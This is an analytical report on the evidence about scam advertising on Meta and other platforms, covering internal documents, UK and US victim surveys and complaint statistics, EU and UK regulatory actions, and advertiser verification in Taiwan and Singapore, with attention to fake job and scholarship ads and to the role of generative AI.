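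Rates of banned ads were also high before the current tools existed. In 2020 the journalists Craig Silverman and Ryan Mac obtained an internal study of thousands of ads from Chinese clients, in which nearly 30% broke at least one Facebook policy. Indicator, a newsletter Silverman co-runs, covered the study again after the Reuters article on China appeared. In 2022, another internal analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers on Meta's platforms were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, sometimes on the day they open. These studies and the 19% figure for 2024 measured different things, so they can't show a trend, but scammers could evidently produce many bad ads without chatbots.

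Staff also noticed that scams on Meta's platforms decline worldwide during Golden Week, the October holiday when hundreds of millions of Chinese people travel. Fully automated scams would continue through the holiday, so the drop suggests that scammers still relied on people for at least some of the work, perhaps buying accounts or answering replies. Reuters does not report how large the drop was or in which years staff measured it.

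In a lawsuit filed in May 2026, Santa Clara County in California alleges that Meta's AI tools help scammers create and optimize their ads, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta*, a page by BLB&G, one of the law firms on the case. The variants that Meta's tool offered Horwitz are an example of such help, though he declined them.

BLB&G's page also describes the $7 billion from "higher risk" ads as more than 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, but it is about 4%. The 10% figure belongs to the broader estimate that includes gambling and banned goods. Much of the later litigation relies on the same documents (TNW, *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*), so it does not independently confirm them. The European Commission investigated separately, and its preliminary view is that scam ads on Meta's platforms drew billions of impressions in the EU (Smalley,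 2026, *European Commission*).

### Google and TikTok

No comparable documents from Google, TikTok or another platform seem to have become public, and some of what is known about those platforms comes from Meta's own files. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, but gave no reasons. Propellerfish's consultants heard similar views in China, where would-be rule-breakers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent, TikTok's stricter, and Google's identity checks thorough.

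These opinions come from people who try to get bad ads approved, so they are probably well informed. But someone who has given up on Google may know little about how well its current checks work, and neither source gives a number. In a May 2025 presentation, Meta's safety staff estimated that about one in three successful US scams used a Meta platform. It is hard to compare platforms using that estimate, because it depends on how many people use each platform as well as on how well each one screens ads.

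Platformer instead compared how many scam ads each company removed. Google removed 415 million in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November, which Platformer took as a sign that Meta was doing worse. The totals can't support that conclusion, because they also depend on how many scam ads each company receives, and Google sells more ads than Meta.

Meta prefers to cite user reports. In November 2025, Stone said that reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), published the next month, gives a fall of more than 50% over 15 months. A decline that large probably reflects some real improvement, but some users may also have stopped reporting. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%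 of these reports. The staff's goal was to dismiss no more than 75% in future.

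## Surveys of victims and complaint statistics

Audits and internal records count ads, or the money that scammers spend on them. To learn how many people lose money, researchers have to survey the public or count victims' complaints. Surveys reach victims who never complained, but the answers depend on memory and question wording. Complaint statistics include dates and amounts lost, but only for the small share of victims who complain.

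### Ofcom's survey

For Ofcom's *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned 4,285 UK adults online in December 2024. YouGov first showed them examples of paid ads on search engines, social media and video sites, and told them to ignore ads in emails and on other websites. It also defined fraud as deliberate deception aimed at taking someone's money or possessions.

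About half of the respondents (51%) said they had ever seen a paid ad they suspected was a scam. Of those, 36%, or about 18% of all adults, saw such ads more than half the time they went online. These answers measure how many scam ads people notice. If one ad impression in 35 goes to a scam, as Corrons and colleagues later estimated for the EU and UK, anyone who scrolls past a few dozen ads a day sees a scam almost daily. Many of the other 49% have probably seen scam ads without suspecting them.

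Thirty percent of respondents had engaged with a scam ad at least once, for example by clicking on it or following its instructions. Of these respondents, 26% lost money on the most recent occasion, including about 18% who lost less than £100, 6% who lost between £100 and £999, and about 3% who lost more.

Young adults were more likely than adults overall to engage with scam ads and, once they had, to lose money. Among 18 to 24-year-olds, 39% had engaged with a scam ad, and 36% of those had lost money the last time. About 14% of the age group therefore lost money on their most recent encounter, compared with 8% of all adults. Only about 180 people in this age group had engaged with a scam ad, so the 36% could be off by seven percentage points either way. Young people may be easier to deceive, or they may just see more ads. Many of them are also looking for a first job or money for their studies,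 but YouGov did not ask what the ads offered, so it is unknown how many of these losses involved jobs or scholarships.

The survey question that comes closest to covering recruitment scams asked what happened after people engaged with an ad. Scammers contacted 24% of them, most often by email or phone, and 41% of those contacted lost money. That implies a loss rate of roughly 21% among those not contacted. The scammers' messages may have persuaded more people to pay, but scammers may also go back to people who have already paid.

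### Why another poll found three times as many victims

A quarter of UK adults said they had lost money after clicking on an ad that turned out to be a scam, according to Public First's *1 in 4 UK adults say they have lost money* (2026). The research company polled 2,008 people online between May 29 and June 1, 2026, for the financial company Revolut, and estimated that about 13.5 million people had lost money this way. Ofcom's figures seem to give a much lower number, because 26% of 30% is about 8%, or a little over four million adults.

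Part of the gap comes from the survey questions. According to the questionnaire in its *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research Technical Report* (2026), Ofcom asked people whether they had *ever* engaged with a scam ad, but asked how much they had lost only the *last* time. Someone who lost £500 in 2022 and clicked on another scam ad in 2024 without paying counts as having lost nothing. The share of adults who have ever lost money to a scam ad is therefore at least 8% and at most 30%, the share who have ever engaged with one.

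Public First's 25% is between these limits, but close to the upper one. Suppose each engagement carries a 26% chance of losing money, regardless of earlier engagements. After three engagements, about 59% of people would have lost money at least once, or 18% of all adults. To reach 25%, everyone who had ever engaged with a scam ad would need to have done so about six times. That seems like a lot, so the difference between "ever" and "last time" probably explains much of the gap but not all.

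Public First's result may also cover more kinds of ads, such as those in emails and on news sites, which Ofcom told people to ignore. Broad wording can raise these figures considerably. *The ripples of fraud*, by the consumer group Which?, reports that 14% of the more than 8,000 UK adults surveyed in August 2025 had personally experienced a scam of any kind in the past year. Yet in the Advertising Association's *Scam ads*, 21% of the public said that an ad had scammed or "purposely misled" them in the past 12 months. Scam ads can't have more victims than all scams combined, so unless the polls date from very different times, many of the 21% were probably thinking of ads that merely exaggerated.

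The polls were also 18 months apart, and scam ads may have become more common or more convincing in that time. But if the true share had been 8% in December 2024, about nine million adults, or 17% of all adults, would have had to lose money to a scam ad for the first time by June 2026. That is hard to believe, because at the rate Which? found, no more than about 21% of adults would have experienced any kind of scam over the same period, including scams by phone and text message.

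Chance can't explain the gap either, since the margin of error is about two percentage points for Public First's figure and one for the 8%. Both companies weighted their results to match the population but reached only people who answer online polls. Some of those people answer carelessly, which tends to inflate the figures for uncommon experiences, and the two companies may differ in how well they screen out careless respondents.

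The polls disagree by a similar amount about how often people see scam ads. Both have a headline figure of 51%, but Ofcom's is the share who had ever seen one, while Public First's is the share who said they saw them "very often" or "fairly often". The nearest figure in Ofcom's survey is the 18% who saw them more than half the time they went online. That is a stricter test than "fairly often", so the wording of the question probably matters here too.

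Revolut has an interest in a high number. It argues in its *Consumer Security and Financial Crime Report FY 2025* that fraud mostly starts outside financial platforms, with Meta's platforms the main source. A sponsor can choose the questions and the headline but has less influence over the answers, and Public First is bound by the rules of the British Polling Council. Ofcom also has some interest in the results, since it is drafting a code of practice on fraudulent ads. The share of UK adults who have ever lost money to a scam ad is probably between 8% and 25%.

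### Can people recognize a scam ad?

YouGov also showed each respondent five ads in random order and asked whether they were genuine.

| Ad | Genuine? | Said genuine | Said scam or not genuine | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free vouchers for the supermarket Tesco | No | 8% | 85% | 7% |
| Deepfake image of a celebrity's arrest | No | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Heating grants, with a picture of the consumer champion Martin Lewis | No | 23% | 59% | 18% |
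| Search ad in the name of the mobile network Lycamobile | No | 38% | 37% | 24% |
| 15% discount from the telecoms company TalkTalk | Yes | 66% | 15% | 19% |

On average, 66% of people judged an ad correctly. They had the most trouble with the plainest ad, a search result made up of text and links. Two thirds of the people who thought it was genuine said its web links seemed legitimate. A scammer doesn't need AI to write an ad like that. A plain job ad with a plausible link is probably more like this search result than like the ad for Tesco vouchers.

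The deepfake was easy to spot mainly because the scene was absurd. A generated picture of a smiling recruiter would give people much less to notice. Which? seems to have created the Tesco ad as a test and got it past Facebook's review, so most of the public judged it better than Facebook did.

Public First ran its own test with real Revolut ads and fake ones it had made with off-the-shelf AI tools. On average, people judged five in eight correctly (the company's announcement has "fine in eight", evidently a misprint). That is 63%, close to YouGov's result and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share who felt able to spot a scam ad almost halved after the test.

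More than half of the participants wrongly flagged at least one genuine ad, but this may reflect only a modest error rate per ad. If each person saw four genuine ads and had a 16% chance of flagging each one, about half would flag at least one. In YouGov's test, 15% flagged the TalkTalk ad. Public First doesn't say how many of its ads were genuine, or give separate results for real and fake ones.

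Even a 15% error rate for genuine ads would matter, because most ads are honest. YouGov's respondents recognized the four fakes 66% of the time on average. If they judged a feed in which 2.8% of ad impressions were scams equally well, only about 11% of the impressions they suspected would be scams. This estimate rests on just five ads, one of them genuine, but it suggests that platforms can't simply trust users' suspicions. Mistaken suspicion is also bad for small employers that few applicants have heard of. In Public First's poll, 78% said scam ads made them less trusting of unfamiliar brands.

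In both tests, the questions themselves put people on their guard. Someone scrolling through a feed while looking for work would probably do worse.

### What people trust in an ad

In June 2025, YouGov followed up with 30 people, half of whom had suffered losses from fraudulent ads. The participants collected screenshots of ads for five days, then discussed the subject online for three days. They thought health and finance were the areas most prone to scam ads, but also named job postings, solar panels, online dating and smartphones. Ofcom reports nothing more about jobs, and none of the ads that YouGov showed the participants offered a job or a scholarship.

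Participants distrusted ads with obviously AI-generated pictures, even when these weren't deepfakes of real people, because they wanted to see the real product. They also worried that AI was making scams harder to spot. But they trusted good grammar and polished production. One man trusted high-quality video because it suggested "a legitimate company putting legitimate money behind a project". Cheap generators make such polish much weaker evidence that a company is legitimate.

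Victims had often noticed something odd, such as an unusual payment method, but dismissed it because they had already seen good pictures, a large following and a working website. One woman buying snacks continued even after the checkout asked for her bank details. The same request would look less odd from a scammer posing as an employer.

A few participants also mistakenly assumed that "sponsored" meant the platform had checked the ad. In the survey, 38% of those who believed the Lycamobile ad gave its sponsored label as a reason.

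Ofcom concludes from the discussions that AI has made existing problems "more intense rather than introducing entirely new ones". This is plausible, but the worries of 30 people are weak evidence for it, and the survey contains no measurements from before generative tools became common.

### Losses reported to the FTC

People in the United States reported losing about $16 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, around 25% more than in 2024, according to the FTC. Scams that began on social media accounted for $2.1 billion, more than scams that began through any other contact method. The FTC reports these losses for each year since 2020.

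| Year | Reported losses to scams that began on social media | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million | |
| 2021 | $789 million | +202% |
| 2022 | $1.2 billion | +52% |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | +25% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | +27% |
| 2025 | $2.1 billion | +11% |

Losses more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, and almost all of that increase came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They grew by about 75% over the next three years. If generative tools were the main cause of the increase, growth should have sped up after 2022, but it slowed. The tools may still have kept losses rising after the effects of the pandemic faded.

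The 2025 figure is somewhat low because the FTC collected no reports during that year's government shutdown, which lasted about six weeks. If losses continued at the same rate and nobody reported them later, the full-year total would be about $2.4 billion and growth would be about 25%, similar to the two previous years.

Only some of these scams began with an ad. More than 40% of the people who lost money to scams on social media said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. Investment scams, which often began with an ad or a post, had the highest reported losses at $1.1 billion. Romance scams were second at $298 million, so reported losses to job scams that began on social media must have been lower than that.

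Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) gives the FTC's breakdown of losses by platform: $794 million for Facebook, $425 million for WhatsApp and $234 million for Instagram. Meta owns all three, so about 70% of the losses began on its platforms. The split between them is less certain, because a victim who clicks on a Facebook ad and then chats with a recruiter on WhatsApp could name either.

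### Job scams by year

Reported losses to job and employment agency scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to the FTC. Reports nearly tripled over the same period, to more than 105,000, so the average loss per report rose from roughly $2,500 to $4,800. These figures include scams that began with a text message, a phone call or a listing on a job board, so they don't measure losses from fake job ads alone.

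Complaints about online job scams continued to rise in 2025. Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, reports that they were 19% higher in the first half of the year than in the same months of 2024, with losses of almost $300 million. For the last quarter, KJRH's *Job recruitment scams could cost job seekers thousands of dollars* gives 25,002 reports, losses of $150.4 million and a median loss of $2,000, in a wider category that includes fake business opportunities. The federal government shutdown covered nearly half of that quarter, so the usual rate of reports was probably a good deal higher.

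A median loss of $2,000 is far above what most people in Ofcom's survey lost. Job scams may cost victims more than the average scam ad does, since a task scam demands a larger deposit at each step. But people are also more likely to report a large loss than a small one.

### The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is one of the few official sources that try to count AI-related fraud. Its analysts can label a complaint as AI-related in addition to giving it a crime type. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of about one million complaints in 2025 had this label, with losses of about $893 million.

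| Crime type | All complaints | Complaints labeled AI-related | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 (2.8%) | $363 million | $12.6 million (3.5%) |
| Advance fee | 7,762 | 105 (1.4%) | $156 million | $1.6 million (1.1%) |
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

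Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses and employment fraud for 1.4%. But a complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence in some way, so the category could presumably include a fake "AI trading" platform that used no AI, or a fake job offer to train chatbots.

Some of the 691 employment complaints may not involve fake jobs. The FBI's example is an applicant who uses a synthetic voice in an online interview, usually to get into a company's computer network, in which case the employer is the victim. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many job seekers have fallen for AI-generated offers, and could be too high or too low.

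The FBI defines employment fraud as cases in which people believe they are legitimately employed and lose money, or launder money or goods, during that employment. An applicant who only handed over a passport scan might not fit this definition. The FBI also assigns each complaint a single crime type, so it could count a task scam that demanded cryptocurrency deposits as investment fraud.

The totals for employment fraud are more useful than the AI label, which the FBI did not report for earlier years. Losses rose from $70 million in 2023 to $264 million in 2024 and $363 million in 2025, and complaints rose from 15,443 to 20,044 and then 24,688. The average loss per complaint rose from about $4,500 to $13,200 and then $14,700.

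The average loss tripled in a single year as complaints increased. It should have fallen if cheap generation had mainly made small scams profitable. More persuasive conversations could have caused the rise, but so could the spread of task scams, which ask victims for growing deposits and work just as well when a person writes the messages. A few very large losses could also have raised the average, and the FBI doesn't publish the median.

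People in their thirties filed the most employment complaints, closely followed by those in their twenties and forties. People in their twenties lost about $7,300 per complaint and people in their fifties about $27,500, probably because older people have more savings to lose. So although young adults in Ofcom's survey lost money to scam ads more often, much of the money lost to fake jobs comes from people in the middle or near the end of their careers.

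### Reports to the British ad regulator

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, takes reports only about paid ads, so its figures are more relevant to ad review than the American ones, but they are very small. The ASA received 2,589 reports of potential scams in 2025 and sent platforms 169 alerts asking them to remove ads, according to its *A year in scams*. Platforms confirmed removal within 48 hours in 96% of cases, up from 70% in 2024.

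Ten of the 169 alerts, or 6%, concerned deepfake videos, all of them about cryptocurrency. The ASA believes that many more of the ads and websites used AI in some form, including pictures of company owners who don't exist. The ASA's judgment is better evidence than a victim's impression because its staff examined the ads, but it does not describe how it identified AI. Jobs and scholarships are not among the four trends it highlights, which are deepfake videos, celebrity endorsements, retail scams and ads in mobile games.

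Few people report scam ads to the ASA. If 8% of UK adults lost money the last time they engaged with a scam ad, the 2,589 reports the ASA received amount to about one for every 1,600 people who lost money. The comparison is rough because those losses happened over several years, but no plausible correction would make the total a good measure of how many scam ads people see.

### Why most victims don't report

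The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American nonprofit that handles complaints about businesses. That would mean about 21 victims for every complaint. Total losses are probably less than 21 times the reported losses, because people who complain are likely to have lost more than those who don't.

In Ofcom's survey, 43% of those who had engaged with a scam ad said they had reported it, but this includes telling the platform or their bank. Only 8%, fairly close to the American figure, had told Action Fraud, then the national reporting center. Another 23% took no action. Of these, 27% said they didn't know what to do or whom to tell, 23% thought a report would make no difference, and about 14% gave reasons related to fear or embarrassment.

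Victims of job scams often recognize the fraud late or never. Those who have passed on stolen money for a fake employer may also stay silent because they are afraid of the police.

Changes in the share of victims who report fraud can also look like changes in the amount of fraud. Publicity about task scams probably leads more victims to recognize the fraud and complain. The American agencies received more complaints about job scams in 2025, and the Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2026) also reports a rise in employment scams that year, so a real increase seems likely, though its size is much harder to estimate.

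### Why victims seldom know whether AI was used

A victim sees only the finished ad and a series of messages. If a scammer wrote the messages in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate them, as in the cases OpenAI described, the victim would receive ordinary English. Text is probably the most common thing scammers generate and the hardest to recognize as AI-generated, so complaints will tend to miss it. Complaints are more likely to mention AI when a deepfake was clumsy enough to notice or the victim later saw a warning about it.

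Public First's *Nearly two thirds (64%) say digital scams and fraud have increased*, a separate poll for the identity-verification company Tools for Humanity, found that 68% of people said they had mistaken AI-generated content for the real thing. Respondents could report only the mistakes they had discovered. Tools for Humanity sells a way to prove that a user is human, so it benefits if people find this result alarming.

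People can also overestimate the role of AI. In the Revolut poll, 80% thought that the number of scam ads using AI had grown over the past year, but few could have checked. News coverage of deepfakes would lead people to give the same answer whether or not the number had grown.

The FBI reports that investment complaints mentioning AI involved $632 million, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. It takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

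### Scholarship scams and the $1.3 billion figure

Scholarship scams barely appear in these statistics. The FBI's list of crime types has no category for them. A student's complaint could be classified as advance fee fraud if they paid a "processing cost", as lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud if the scammer claimed they had won an award, or as identity theft or phishing if the scammer asked for personal data. The FTC's review of social media scams doesn't mention scholarships, and neither Ofcom nor the ASA gives a number for them.

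Small losses make underreporting worse. Someone who loses a $40 application fee has little reason to complain, and a scholarship applicant who hears nothing may assume that another student won.

The often repeated figure of $1.3 billion in scholarship scam losses in 2023 can't be a count of losses reported to the FBI. Even if scholarship scammers had taken every dollar in six of the FBI's fraud categories that year, the total would have been about $1.0 billion. Those categories were advance fee fraud ($135 million); lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud ($95 million); identity theft ($126 million); phishing ($19 million); government impersonation ($394 million); and "other" ($240 million).

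It doesn't fit the FTC's data either. Losses to all scams that began on social media came to $1.5 billion that year, and more than half of that was probably from investment scams, if the proportions were similar to those in 2025. Scholarship scammers also use email and letters, but they are unlikely to have taken nearly as much as all social media scammers combined.

The $1.3 billion could instead be an estimate that includes unreported losses, but it would then need a method for estimating them. It would also require a very large number of victims, 2.6 million in one year if each lost $500.

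The $1.3 billion figure may be a total for other crimes that someone attached to scholarship scams. The FBI's 2023 figures for losses to tech support scams ($925 million) and government impersonation ($394 million) add up to $1.32 billion, though the match could be a coincidence. The figure isn't credible without a source that explains how it was calculated.

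## Regulators' findings and the rules they set

Complaint statistics miss most victims, and outside auditors see only what a platform publishes, but regulators can order a company to hand over its own records. They also write rules, and when a rule applies in only one country, comparing that country with others can show the rule's effect. Most regulators have concentrated on investment scams, so their findings are less informative about fake jobs and barely cover fake scholarships.

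### The European Commission's case against Meta

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable, effective steps against them, but it doesn't fine them for each illegal ad they run. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or acted against the risks from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram.

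According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive ads drew billions of impressions in the EU. The announcement gives no exact numbers or time period. The scale fits the audit by Corrons and colleagues, whose count of English-language scam ads implies up to 2.4 billion impressions a year in EU countries. But the two may not be independent, because the Commission also used outside public evidence, perhaps including that audit. It also had better sources in Meta's replies to its formal questions and complaints from the regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria.

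The Commission believes that Meta did not properly assess how likely and how severe the harm from scam ads was, and did not study the tactics that scammers use repeatedly. Its example is ads that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that they have profited from an investment. The Commission doesn't give a figure for how many scam ads used AI, and its announcement doesn't mention jobs. Fake job ads are more likely to use a company's logo than a politician's face.

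On enforcement, the Commission objects mainly to how Meta handles accounts and reports. In its view, Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect the fake accounts that scammers create to post ads in bulk, often automatically, and did not give users adequate tools to report the scam ads they recognized. The risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, which the Commission takes as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience.

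The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams. It also wants Meta to train its human reviewers better, improve detection, and exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organizations. Meta could do all of this without being able to tell whether a person or a model made an ad.

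The exchange with banks may be the most useful of these measures for job seekers. Task scammers seldom ask for a deposit in the ad or on the landing page. But a bank can notice that many customers are paying the same new account, and some of them will tell the bank where they found the job.

Meta said it "firmly" rejected the findings. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the company cited the 159 million scam ads it had taken down in a year and the 16 million accounts it had removed for links to criminal scams. Citing those totals doesn't address the Commission's point about the ads that ran. Meta can now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides.

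If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, so the maximum is at least $12 billion. In the internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta's staff anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In one document from November 2024, they concluded that revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

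Meta would earn $12 billion from "higher risk" scam ads in about 21 months at the $7 billion a year that staff estimated. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than 31 months to reach a preliminary finding. Only part of the $7 billion comes from the EU, so a fine near the maximum would still be a serious loss. But a company that expects a smaller fine, years later, has a weak financial reason to act quickly.

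### What the consumer groups found

*Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organizations, summarizes evidence that 13 BEUC member groups gathered about financial scams on Meta, TikTok and Google. In May 2026, before the Commission announced its finding, the groups filed complaints against all three companies, calling the scams widespread and accusing the platforms of systematically failing to deal with them.

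BEUC says that Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal". This presumably means that Meta rejected the reports and left the ads up, since BEUC goes on to warn about ads that remain online. The reports came from organizations whose staff know consumer law, though these groups may have flagged some legal ads.

The Commission has made no finding on scam ads against TikTok or Google, although BEUC wants it to investigate them too. That makes it hard to say whether Meta is unusually bad or has only received more attention. Two official figures suggest that Meta's share of the problem is large. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than double all other social platforms combined. In February 2024, the Singapore police reported that scammers had reached more than 90% of social media fraud victims there through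 Facebook or Instagram. Both figures also reflect how many people use Meta's apps, and they include scams that used messages and organic posts as well as ads.

### Ofcom's draft code

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to keep users from encountering fraudulent ads, minimize how long such ads stay up, and take them down swiftly once they learn of them. On July 10, 2026, Ofcom published a draft code of practice that explains how platforms could meet these duties.

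According to Ofcom (2026), the duties apply to search services with more than seven million UK users and to the biggest social platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. A social platform that recommends content qualifies if it has at least 34 million UK users, or at least seven million if it also lets users forward or share content. The duties do not cover a specialist job board with a few million users.

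Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) sets out nearly 40 draft measures and acknowledges that no major platform has all of them in place. Each company would first study how fraud appears on its service and which signs point to a risky ad or account. It would have to check that people who open an advertiser account work for the business they claim to represent, ban advertisers that post fraudulent ads, and stop them from coming back. Other measures would protect accounts against takeovers, give the police and other expert bodies a dedicated reporting channel, and set requirements for ad libraries.

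The account check could stop the common recruitment scam of advertising fake vacancies in the name of a famous company, such as the technology jobs on the Singapore police's list. It would do less to stop ads for invented employers, because the scammer does "work for" the fake firm.

For financial ads, Ofcom also wants platforms to check that the advertiser is legally allowed to offer the product, for example because it is registered with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. No equivalent check exists for jobs because no public register lists every genuine vacancy. A platform could look up a scholarship fund in a register of charities, but universities, companies and foreign governments also offer scholarships.

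Ofcom states that generative AI has "significantly reduced the friction and cost" of producing fraudulent ads. In response, it proposes requiring platforms to test the AI tools they offer advertisers for misuse and fix the weaknesses they find. Such testing should catch cases like Horwitz's, in which Meta's software turned his dubious investment ad into a promise of steady weekly income. The measure covers only platforms' own tools, so it would not affect scammers who write their ads with a general chatbot, as those in OpenAI's cases did.

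Ofcom also says it doesn't expect platforms to solve the problem on their own, because fewer scam ads usually mean less revenue and users bear the losses. It adds that Google and Meta dominate the market, so neither has much reason to fear that users will leave. These incentives are the same whether people or machines write the ads.

Ofcom estimates that victims in the UK lose over £200 million a year to scam ads. It thinks the code's measures are worth their cost, which "could be substantial." Even if the code prevented all of the victims' losses, the direct saving would be about 0.5% of the more than £40 billion that advertisers spend online in the UK each year. The case for the code therefore depends partly on how Ofcom values distress, lost trust and the money that fraud brings to organized crime, and on unreported losses, which are hard to estimate.

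None of this is in force yet. The consultation closed on October 2, 2026, and Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027. Parliament then has to approve the code. Ofcom also planned a separate consultation on software that finds fraudulent ads before users see them, the part closest to today's automated ad review. Companies that break the rules could pay fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

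### Whether the British rules cover fake jobs and scholarships

An ad is fraudulent under the Online Safety Act if it amounts to one of the offences the Act lists, which include general fraud as well as breaches of financial services law and misleading statements about financial markets. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 defines the most relevant offence as dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. Fake job ads that lead to a "training fee" and fake scholarships with a "processing cost" both fit this definition, even if nobody pays, because the intention is enough.

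Ads that only collect personal data are less clear-cut, because the scammer has to be after money or property. Someone who sells passport scans or uses them to open bank accounts is after money, but a reviewer can't easily tell that from a scholarship form alone.

The law also affects how far a reviewer has to look. On search services, the ad includes the page that opens after one click, but no pages beyond it. On social media, a platform may use what it knows about the landing page as evidence. In the scheme Group-IB traced, the scammers asked for money on Telegram, well after the first page. Such an ad is illegal from the moment it runs, because the scammer always meant to take money. The platform has to infer that intent from the ad, the first page and the account, and the duty requires only "proportionate" systems.

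The draft code covers only ads that someone pays the platform to show. If a scammer pays an influencer to recommend a fake training program, the code doesn't apply because the platform isn't paid. It is less clear whether the code covers boosted posts, because its definition excludes user-generated content on social media. These cases are still partly regulated, since separate duties already apply to ordinary posts, but a scammer could choose whichever route gets weaker checks.

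### Compulsory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan and Singapore are among the few places that require every advertiser to pass an identity check. Meta studied the effects there, and a December 31, 2025 article that The Pulitzer Prizes republished describes the results. These results are the best available evidence of how a single rule affects the number of scam ads.

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, which would not have covered fake job ads. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but it still did not satisfy them. In 2024 the regulators extended verification to all advertisers, and Meta's staff wrote that the company faced a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's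 entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

A penalty of this size justifies blocking advertisers on much weaker evidence. In the earlier worked example, a wrongful ban cost the platform $1,900 and a missed scammer cost it $100, so it banned advertisers only when it was 95% certain they were scammers. If a missed scammer costs $180,000, blocking an advertiser makes sense at a probability of about 1%. No classifier is good enough to run unverified ads safely under those terms, so the platform verifies everyone. But the fine seems to apply only when the advertiser is unverified, which gives Meta less reason to look for scams among advertisers it has already verified.

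Reuters doesn't say when Singapore's requirement began. The country's home affairs ministry told Reuters that Meta's products have "persistently been the most common platforms used by scammers". After Reuters' inquiries, the authorities said they would broaden their verification measures and asked Meta for a formal explanation.

Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately cut scam ads in the two countries by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that its stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating someone by 94% over a year.

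Both sets of figures could be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on all scam ads, while the ministry measured two kinds of ad over a longer period. Taiwan also built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens report fraudulent ads, and set up partnerships to detect scams. The ministry's figures reflect all of these measures together. Some scammers may have moved to topics the ministry did not count, possibly including jobs, though neither source gives figures for job ads.

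Verification probably left many bad advertisers in place. Before the new rules, Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules on false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of it as verified ones. If this means twice the rate, and if verified advertisers brought in 55% of revenue in Taiwan, as they did worldwide in 2024, then about 12% of verified advertising broke the rules, compared with 25% of unverified advertising. If verification had made all advertisers behave like the verified group, violations would have fallen by 31%, close to the 29% that Meta measured for scam ads.

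The calculation mixes measures and shares from different places, so the match may be partly luck. It still helps explain why an identity check might remove less than a third of the problem. The remaining advertisers have passed the check and break the rules anyway, like the verified political advertisers that the Tech Transparency Project found in the United States. The check's effect could grow over time, because a banned advertiser needs a new identity to come back. It could also shrink as scammers learn to rent verified accounts or produce false documents, which are now easier to make with AI.

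### Scam ads that move to other countries

Many scammers target several countries with the same campaign. When Meta's system couldn't show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in the other countries. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added that the harm would move too. Verification therefore cost Meta little.

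If a scammer divides a $400 budget evenly among Taiwan and three other countries, each gets $100. After Taiwan blocks the ads, the same budget buys about $133 of ads in each of the other three. Spending falls by 100% in Taiwan and rises by a third in each of the other countries, but the total doesn't change. Comparing Taiwan with one of those countries would overstate the rule's effect even more, because spending there has risen. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless the company enforced it everywhere.

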